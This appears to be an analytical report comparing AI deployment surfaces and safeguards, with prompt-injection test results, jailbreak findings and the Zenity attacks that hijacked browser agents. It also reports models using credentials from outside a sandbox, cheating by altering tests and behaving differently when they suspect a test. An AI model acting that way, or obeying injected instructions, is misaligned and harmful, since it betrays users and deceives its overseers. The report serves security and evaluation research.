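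A criminal group or a hostile state could easily spare six hours of expert time. An attacker has to do this work only once, and can then use a program to send thousands of requests through an API. Account enforcement might still catch the program, but a universal jailbreak leaves few failed attempts to notice, as with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI does not report whether its reviewers would have noticed the institute's testers.

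However, in separate tests by outside experts, the final launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. As with ChatGPT agent, fixing known weaknesses does not show how long another expert would need to find a new one. The institute's six hours is the only published measure of that time, and it applies to a version OpenAI has since changed.

The jailbreak shows that OpenAI could not yet treat its filters as reliable against a skilled attacker. OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-5.5 widely therefore depended more on enforcement, which it described in detail but tested less publicly. The jailbreak doesn't show that somebody could carry out a serious attack with the model, because the attacker would still need a target and a way in, and the model would have to be good enough at the rest of the work.

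### What the one-day gap shows

The delay is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the API needed its own safeguards. OpenAI decided separately about each surface, and it published a description of the API safeguards when it opened the API. The card was then useful to customers deciding, for example, whether to send safety identifiers.

OpenAI had already been discussing the safeguards with partners, and some, including the basic design of the monitor, were older than GPT-5.5. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI built or tested them in a day. OpenAI may not have learned much from the first day of use either, since one day is enough to notice a serious fault but probably not to find an attacker who works patiently over several weeks. OpenAI gives no figures comparing the risk on the two surfaces before or after the API opened.

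ChatGPT doesn't always get a new model first either. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. With GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI reversed the April order, releasing the Astra and Sol versions for businesses, professionals and developers first and a version for everyday chat about a week later, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report. The chat version was a different variant, so this was not quite one model moving between surfaces.

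A staged release reduces risk most if the developer is willing to stop between stages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back an entire update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". That decision protected users on every surface, while a one-day delay to the API protected only against harm through the API, and only for a day.

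### Restricting who can use the model

Anthropic had been more cautious earlier in April. On 7 April it published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but offered the model only to partner organisations. Anthropic therefore had to rely on its partners to use the model responsibly and protect their accounts, but it did not have to argue that its filters would stop a determined stranger. Responsible use and account security are easier to check for a limited list of organisations than for the public.

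In June, Anthropic offered the public a model of this class for the first time, releasing it as Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. It kept that division in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two versions differ only in their safeguards, so a member of the public who gets past Fable's safeguards has a model as capable as Mythos.

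In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the filters on Fable 5.2 as no weaker than those on version 5.1. The two statements are compatible, because a filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a new model to a small group of partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

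OpenAI has divided its trusted users into more groups. In August it introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for most defensive work, such as checking code and analysing malware. Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including writing and testing exploits.

Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reported OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.6 models completed the same set of prompts at rates of 1.5%, 2.0%, 57.3% or 95.0%, depending on the version and the user's access. Part of the difference came from filters that OpenAI removes for approved defenders, and the rest came from training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Whether it is true that "GPT-5.6 refuses hacking requests" therefore depends on the customer.

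Readers can make the same mistake with capability results. When OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on writing exploits, it noted that they came from tests with Daybreak Blue access, not from the version most people could use. These tests are a reasonable way to measure what an attacker might gain by defeating the filters, but the scores would mislead someone who wanted to know how the ordinary product behaves.

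GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest limits. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first. API requests must come from approved networks by default, so stolen credentials alone are not enough to gain access. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour fits what the customer is authorised to do.

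Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to a much wider group. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argued that this put capabilities comparable to those of GPT-6 Cyber on open sale, and that banks should assume attackers have them. The argument leaves out the safeguards that make the ordinary version refuse much of what GPT-6 Cyber will do, but a customer with a working universal jailbreak might have those capabilities. Restricting only the specialised model gives less protection as the public model becomes stronger.

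### Differences between surfaces in late 2026

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High, and it tightened access to match. With GPT-5.6, a defender with Daybreak Blue access could have some of the filters removed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer reduced refusals at launch only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the card. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak than their predecessors, so it adjusted the kinds of high-risk request they refuse. According to thezvi, this only partly solved the problem.

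Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.2 block penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits and most biology research. The less capable Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, the filters on version 5.2 made about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology than those on version 5.1. Anthropic's test covered claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork together, so the figures don't show whether the filters interrupt programmers more often than people who chat.

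The same safeguard can have different effects on different surfaces.

| Event | In the developer's own app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's safeguards flag an action | ChatGPT or Codex asks the user to review it | The task stops |
| Filters block a request to Claude Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers instead | The customer's software receives a refusal |
| OpenAI detects suspected hacking | OpenAI can act against the user's account | OpenAI can restrict one end user if the customer sends identifiers, or otherwise the whole organisation |
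| An agent reaches an action that needs confirmation | OpenAI sets the policy | The developer can customise the policy |

Notebookcheck, a technology news site, described how OpenAI handles flagged actions. An app can ask the user about the action, but an API program may be running when nobody is there to answer, so stopping is safer. But stopping can leave a customer with a half-finished job, and OpenAI admitted that the safeguards caused more friction at launch than it wanted.

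Fable's fallback also depends on who wrote the app. Heloir Yan pointed out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic automatically passes refused requests to Opus 4.8 only in software it controls. A business that uses the API has to write its own code to handle refusals. That code could send the request to an older Claude model, as Anthropic does, or to another company's model with weaker filters. Anthropic has blocked the request in both cases, but it does not control what the customer does next.

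Some newer safeguards depend on what the model can do, not on which product it is in. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for signs that the model is doing something its user did not authorise. This covers coding agents that customers build on the API as well as Codex. Dividing risk this way seems better than dividing it by product name, since a simple question in Codex may be harmless while an API customer's agent may have access to a company's finances.

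OpenAI also uses these models itself, which creates different risks. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it has released to outside users. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI considers whether a model working on its research could alter test results, introduce vulnerabilities into research software or give misleading reports of experiments. Each action might look like ordinary work, but together they could weaken the safeguards on later models. Filters against malicious customers don't address this risk because the user is an OpenAI researcher with a legitimate request, so OpenAI uses monitoring and containment. The reviewer doubted that these would be enough "if it mattered most".

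The product affected the results when Anthropic tested the abilities of Mythos 5.2, as it did in SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent. In one exercise, 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, another review by thezvi, Anthropic wrote that teams also had serious practical problems, some caused by the product surfaces and tools they were using. The same model with better tools might have helped them more.

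### Limits set by the US government

In 2026, the US government also affected who could use the most capable models. Bike4Mind's archive page for the system card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a government export-control directive. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. On 26 June, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 with a preview limited, at the government's request, to a small group of partners. OpenAI had given the government the partners' names and still planned a general release within weeks, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

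These limits did not come from the developers' safety arguments. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that it believed in broad access and called its safeguards its most robust yet. A customer relying only on the developer's assessment could not have predicted whether the model would be available.

### Open weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because every user reached it through services that Anthropic could switch off. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anybody can download and run it. The developer then controls no product surface and cannot recall the copies. An attacker who downloads the model is in the same position as someone who has stolen the weights of a closed model.

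This also affects the case for restricting closed models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a strong point for tasks that open-weight models do well, because restricting GPT-6.2 there inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. For tasks that only the newest closed models can do, the restrictions give defenders time to find and repair flaws first, if enough of them have access.

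A closed model can also lose some of that advantage without anyone stealing its parameters. In adversarial distillation, somebody collects a model's answers without permission and uses them to train another model, which learns some of the abilities but may have none of the safeguards. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI says it is especially concerned about hidden reasoning, the working a model produces before it answers, because this can contain useful training material that the answer leaves out.

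OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. This improvement applies only to the hidden reasoning. The API still has to give customers harmless answers about coding and defence, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model trained on many such answers may also learn skills that are useful for attacks.

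## Controlled tests: the same model with different tools and safeguards

OpenAI's figures on hidden reasoning compare an old model behind old safeguards with a new model behind new ones. Attackers did far worse against the new combination, but the figures can't be used to work out how much of the improvement came from the model. A controlled test can separate the two causes by keeping the model the same, changing one thing in the product around it, such as a filter or a tool, and running the same tasks again. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the change to the product caused the difference.

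The furniture shop could test its refund agent by sending it the same 500 dishonest refund requests twice, once with staff approval required for every payment and once without, and counting the bad refunds each time. The difference would show how much the approval step helps with those 500 requests, but not how well it would work against new lies or once staff have stopped reading the requests.

The model in a test may also differ from the one customers get. According to thezvi, the version of Mythos 5.2 Anthropic gave METR to examine was stronger at AI research than the released version. This is safer than the reverse, since a test of the stronger version is unlikely to understate the risk.

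### Browser agents with and without outer defences

Anthropic ran a test of this kind for Claude Opus 5 and reported it in the model's system card on 24 July 2026. The company built 129 web environments containing prompt injections by professional red-teamers, and ran the model in them through Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. Anthropic chose environments in which the model would always see the attack, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never visits a malicious page.

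Each model faced the attacks first without any defences outside the model, and then with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for browsing. In auto mode, prompt injection probes check what the agent's tools return, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier then checks the actions the model tries to take and blocks those that look dangerous. An attack therefore has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

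Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. These results are with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts.

| Model | Attempts, no outer defences | Scenarios, no outer defences | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
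| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode made a bigger difference than the choice of model. It cut the success rate of injections against Mythos 5 from nearly a third of attempts to zero, and with it on, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. The test with auto mode on therefore no longer distinguishes a model that obeyed almost a third of the injections without it from one that obeyed fewer than one in a hundred.

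Without outer defences, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5, a larger model. Attacks succeeded four times as often per attempt against Opus 5, but the number of scenarios in which they succeeded was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. The attacks that beat Opus 5 worked repeatedly, with about 48 successes across its 11 scenarios, compared with 12 across Sonnet 5's 9. The success rate per attempt matters to an attacker who can send only one message, while the number of vulnerable scenarios matters more to one who can keep trying.

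The 3.7% rate doesn't apply to any customer using Opus 5 in Cowork, because Cowork always runs the probes, even with auto mode off. Anthropic left the probes out to show how the model behaves alone. It gives no browser result for the model with probes but no classifier, so a customer who leaves auto mode off knows only that the rate is probably between zero and 3.7%. Anthropic also doesn't report how each defence performed alone in the browser test. Its claim that the two fail independently is plausible, since they look at different things, but these results don't test it. The card still gives customers more information than OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, which reported injection scores only for the model without the product's monitors.

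An older test produced a similar pattern. In 2025 Anthropic tested four models in its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with the safeguards it had first launched, and with an improved set. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment. For Opus 4.5, the original safeguards cut the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set cut it to 1.4%. For Sonnet 4, an earlier model, the improved set cut the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%, so attacks succeeded much less often against the weaker model with good safeguards than against the stronger model with none. A buyer learns little from a result reported "with safeguards" unless the developer specifies which ones.

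### Coding and computer use

Anthropic tested two other surfaces with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it learns what works. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios, where the model operates a graphical interface by clicking and typing. The extra safeguard in these tests was the probes, without the classifier. The percentages below are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once in brackets. All results are with extended thinking.

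| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |

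In coding, the probes removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks on three of the models and hardly any of those on Mythos 5. They also helped Opus 4.8 much less in computer use than in coding. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested on one model or surface will work as well on another.

Some of these differences are tiny. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in computer use without extended thinking, turning the probes on appeared to raise the attack success rate from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic points out that this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which is noise. All of the successful attacks on Opus 5 in computer use came from one of the 14 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 30%.

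The tables don't support ranking the surfaces by risk, because the attackers and the number of attempts also differed. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in browsing, but that ratio of about 66 doesn't isolate the effect of the surface. In coding, Shade had practised on earlier models and reused what it had learned on the new ones. In computer use it practised directly on the test cases, and in browsing the attacks came from people. Comparing models within one surface is fairer, and their order changes from surface to surface. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack in coding and browsing, but in computer use both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did better.

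VentureBeat made a similar comparison between surfaces for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios Anthropic used in July. If the February test also used 14 scenarios, the gap between them comes from only three scenarios and is less precise than it looks.

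In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula noted that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The July figures partly support them, because Mythos 5 did badly in the browser test without defences and gained least from the probes in coding. But no browser attack succeeded against it with auto mode on, so the weakness matters most to a company that builds its own browser agent on the model without an equivalent of auto mode.

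### Instructions and fallback models

Adding a system prompt to a product takes much less work than adding a new classifier. Anthropic tested its models through the API with no system prompt and again with the one it uses on claude.ai. One test consisted of 120 conversations in which a simulated user pushed step by step towards election manipulation, such as targeting voters by their psychological profiles. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations both with and without the prompt. Opus 4.8 went from 90% to 93% with the prompt, and Sonnet 5 went from 91% to 87%. The margins of error were mostly four or five points, so the prompt had no clear effect on this test.

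On harmful requests more broadly, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt did improve Opus 5's behaviour, and in September it reported the same for the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An API customer who writes no safety instructions may therefore get somewhat less safe behaviour than someone using the same model in the chat app, though the size of the difference depends on the subject.

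A safeguard can also make some results worse. When Anthropic's filters block certain requests to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic ran its alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or recklessness, on both this combination and Opus 5 alone. The combination scored slightly worse on some measures because Opus 4.8 is less well behaved. Anthropic still believes the combination is safer overall, since the older model is less capable of causing harm. That is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement that the lower capability matters more than the worse behaviour, and the alignment scores measure only behaviour.

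### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Participants in a competition looked for injections that would make leading models do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money, in 28 scenarios. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model.

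Opus 5 had the lowest rates of the models in Anthropic's comparison. The last column below shows the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts if each attempt independently had the same chance of success as the first, using the formula from the theory section.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
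| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

For all three models, repeated attempts raised the attack success rate less than they would have if each attempt were independent. This is probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others are weak, so an attacker who has failed several times is probably facing a resistant one. An earlier Gray Swan test showed this pattern more clearly, over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 99%.

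Attackers were still ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 with 15 attempts as with one. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Success rates also differ between versions of GPT-5.6. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A company that switched from Sol to Luna and changed nothing else would more than double the rate at which attackers succeed within 15 attempts.

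The comparison between companies is not fully controlled. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference would tend to favour the rivals, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had developed their attacks partly against that model.

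Anthropic uses this benchmark because its models had perfect or near-perfect scores for several releases on an older one from Gray Swan. Its models may reach similar scores on the new one. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it published. But without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious user requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and Anthropic warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

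### Capability also depends on the setup

Tools and running time affect what a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability with different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can read and write during a task. The model's performance kept rising as the budget grew. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a network in one of ten attempts.

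The budget is part of the deployment context, because a chat subscription limits how much a user can run, whereas an API customer can pay for more. If the institute had stopped at a small budget, it would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do with the model. In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues tell testers to continue until extra effort brings little improvement. A score that is still rising doesn't meet that condition. It is evidence that the model can do at least this much, which is enough to show danger but not safety.

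One success in ten attempts also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. At 10%, an attacker would need about 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, which is cheap if the only cost is tokens. Against a real company, each failed attempt might alert the security staff, so the number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the target as well as the product.

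### How much depends on the model

Tests can also hold the environment fixed and vary the model. In Anthropic's tests in a weakened sandbox, the rate at which models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security also reports rates of 21% for Mythos 5.1, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. The sandbox was equally weak each time, so the difference comes from the models.

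Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, runs models from several developers through the same 25 scenarios and records how often each one cheats on its task. The rates range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same developer can differ widely, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

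With 25 scenarios, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gaps between the best models may therefore reflect only one or two scenarios, and a different selection could change their order. But the choice of scenarios can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

An outer safeguard may be less effective against cheating than auto mode was against prompt injection. Auto mode blocks actions that look dangerous, such as sending a file to an unknown address. A coding agent that cheats might alter a test so that its faulty program passes, using only files it has permission to edit. To block that edit, a filter would have to assess whether it was consistent with the task. Customers probably depend more on their choice of model to prevent misbehaviour within the agent's permissions.

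These results are harder to trust if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic checked transcripts from its automated behaviour tests with tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

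Cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect this awareness has on the model's behaviour. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement in the sandbox came from the model suspecting a test. Running the same scenarios with and without the telltale signs of a test could help.

### What zero successes can establish

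The most striking result in the Opus 5 card is that, with auto mode on, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. Suppose that in a share p of the hostile situations an agent meets, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts. The chance that 129 independent, randomly chosen situations include none of these is (1 − p)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%. So if the scenarios were such a sample, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 2.3%.

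If 1% of situations were vulnerable, the test would still show zero successes 27% of the time, and if 0.5% were, about half the time. Lowering the upper limit on the vulnerable share to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 scenarios without a success.

Lowering the limit to about 0.23% by counting all 1,290 attempts would be valid only if attempts within a scenario were independent. The results without defences suggest they are not. The 48 or so successes against Opus 5 fell in 11 scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have spread them over about 40. Running the test both with and without extended thinking adds little evidence, because the scenarios were the same.

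The 129 scenarios were not a random sample, and the results could overstate or understate the real risk. Real injections are often cruder than those of professional red-teamers, and many agents never encounter one. Anthropic also argues that its tests favour attackers, because real attackers don't know the details of their target and risk being detected with each attempt. But anyone can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account before attacking someone else's, so these obstacles give less protection to products on general sale.

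Attackers can also adapt to the defence. Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, citing a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks that get past published defences. Its tests therefore let attackers refine their methods, but the results depend on what they refine them against. The coding attacker had learned from earlier models. For browsing, Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could rework their injections after seeing what auto mode blocked. A probe might easily catch an injection written to fool only the model, but a patient attacker would look for wording that fools both.

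In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported a live bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the model's system card was published, so the zero result does not include the test that most resembles a real attack.

Anthropic's browser results also don't include how many legitimate actions auto mode stopped, which a company needs to know to judge whether its staff will leave the feature on.

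These limits bear on a dispute over whether anybody can solve prompt injection. Most of the apparent solution is in the product. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both scored zero with auto mode on, but without it attackers fooled Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios and Opus 5 in 11. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* therefore credits the wrong component in its headline. It calls the zero a big deal, partly because OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

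OpenAI has good reason to be pessimistic about prompt injection, since an injection can look like ordinary correspondence. Anthropic also wrote in its 2025 post about the Chrome extension that any web page, document, advertisement or script could carry an attack, and that an agent can do many things an attacker would find useful. No finite set of tests can show that every possible wording of an attack will fail.

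A customer can use a model that attackers sometimes fool if the product limits what a deceived agent can do. If Anthropic's results hold up against attackers who study auto mode, a company could reasonably let an agent read suppliers' websites and draft replies, provided the agent cannot send money or data. To let the agent pay invoices on its own, the company would need a limit that still works when the probes and the classifier both miss the attack.

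## Field evidence: demonstrations and incidents in live products

Anthropic knew how many attacks it had launched in its browser tests, but it had also built the websites, and no real inbox was at risk. Attacks on products already in use involve real accounts, tools and users, but outsiders rarely know how often people used the product without trouble.

A published video of a hijacked browser agent may show the first attempt or the thousandth. Ten reported thefts could mean one theft per thousand sessions or one per hundred million, and some victims never notice. Demonstrations and incident reports are therefore weak evidence about a claim such as "attacks rarely succeed". But one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim such as "the agent cannot spend money without the user's consent", and control arguments often depend on claims of this kind.

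### Attacks on five AI browsers

On 5 August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, the security company Zenity presented attacks on five products that let an AI agent operate a user's browser. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* lists the results. Each attack began with ordinary content, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post. When the user made an everyday request, such as asking for an inbox summary, the agent followed the attacker's hidden instructions using the user's accounts.

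| Product | What Zenity's attacks achieved | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic classified the reports as "informative" |
| Perplexity Comet | Read local files, took over a password manager and gained control of the computer | Perplexity blocked access to local files, and Zenity got past the block twice |
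| ChatGPT Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, bought goods for the attacker on Amazon and exposed private code | OpenAI acknowledged the report and said it had strengthened Atlas |
| Gemini in Chrome | Deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account and gained control of the computer | Google patched every flaw Zenity reported |
| Copilot in Edge | Corrupted a database and leaked the user's browsing history | Microsoft did not patch every flaw |

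Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and it announced a $125 million funding round in the same week, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. It therefore had a commercial reason to pick dramatic examples. Its list also omits the number of attempts behind each success, so readers can't use the table to estimate how often a user of any of these products would come to harm.

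A team at the University of Washington had already found the same underlying weakness in a study of seven AI browsers, which it presented in April. The team examined how well each browser preserved the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. The rule keeps a dubious site in one tab from reading a bank account open in the next. An agent weakens this separation because it can read the dubious page and then act on the bank's page as the user.

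Four of the seven browsers gave attackers a way around the policy. The team carried out a working attack on Atlas, in which a website stole information from a page that had embedded it, and found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky and the least capable. Microsoft, one of the companies the team contacted about its findings, helped fund the research.

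Banks, email providers and the agents' developers all assume that the browser will keep websites apart, and these results show that this assumption can fail. A bank that has tested its own site thoroughly may still be exposed if a customer's browser agent follows instructions in text from elsewhere.

The Washington team saw no clear way to solve the problem without making the browsers less capable. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), a study from June, reports more hopeful results. Its researchers built a mechanism that enforces the policy inside BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. On their own benchmark, the violation rate fell to zero and the browser ran 2% to 6% slower, and tests on ordinary web tasks detected no significant loss of usefulness. Attackers who knew about the mechanism might still get past it, but the result supports putting this protection in the browser's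 software, where it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

### Why Chrome with Gemini did better

SC Media reported that Chrome with Gemini was the only one of the five products in Zenity's study to perform well. The researchers could not get it to interfere with the user's local files and struggled to make it open a malicious address.

Google had described a likely reason eight months earlier. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that restricts the agent to websites relevant to its task, and a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. That model receives only a short description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. A fixed rule also limits model-generated web addresses to known, public ones, which makes it harder to leak data through them.

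Nobody has tested Chrome with and without these measures against Zenity's attacks, so the link is an inference. It fits *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a talk abstract by Zenity's co-founder about the products as a group. Bargury describes safety training for the model as the vendors' main defence, and credits fixed filters and human reviews with making some agents much harder to attack.

But Chrome did well only by comparison. On Zenity's own list, Gemini deleted the user's cloud servers and handed over control of the computer through a developer tool running on it. That is consistent with SC Media's report if the agent could not open local files directly but could operate another program that did. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, which counted more than 20 security issues across the five companies' products, reported a different ranking, in which the researchers considered Atlas the best protected.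 The two outlets may have meant different protections, and a handful of successful attacks per product is too few to rank the products reliably.

The bypasses also qualify the idea that a fixed rule is safer than a filter. Perplexity's rule blocked particular routes to the user's files, and Zenity found others. Google and Microsoft tried to stop their agents from opening programs on the user's own machine, and Zenity quickly got around that too. A rule that lists what is forbidden fails when its author has missed something. Listing what is permitted, as the order system in the furniture shop example does by letting customers see only their own orders, leaves fewer gaps but also blocks more legitimate work.

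### How the companies responded

Zenity told all five companies about its findings before publishing. Some issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended, according to Calcalist. SC Media reported that the companies other than Google said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before. The Washington team reported good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave, but OpenAI and Perplexity declined its report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

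Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and to OpenAI in January 2026. In August, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* still described both sets of findings as unpatched. OpenAI told reporters it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year. Both statements may be accurate, because an update can make a model harder to fool without closing the route an attacker used.

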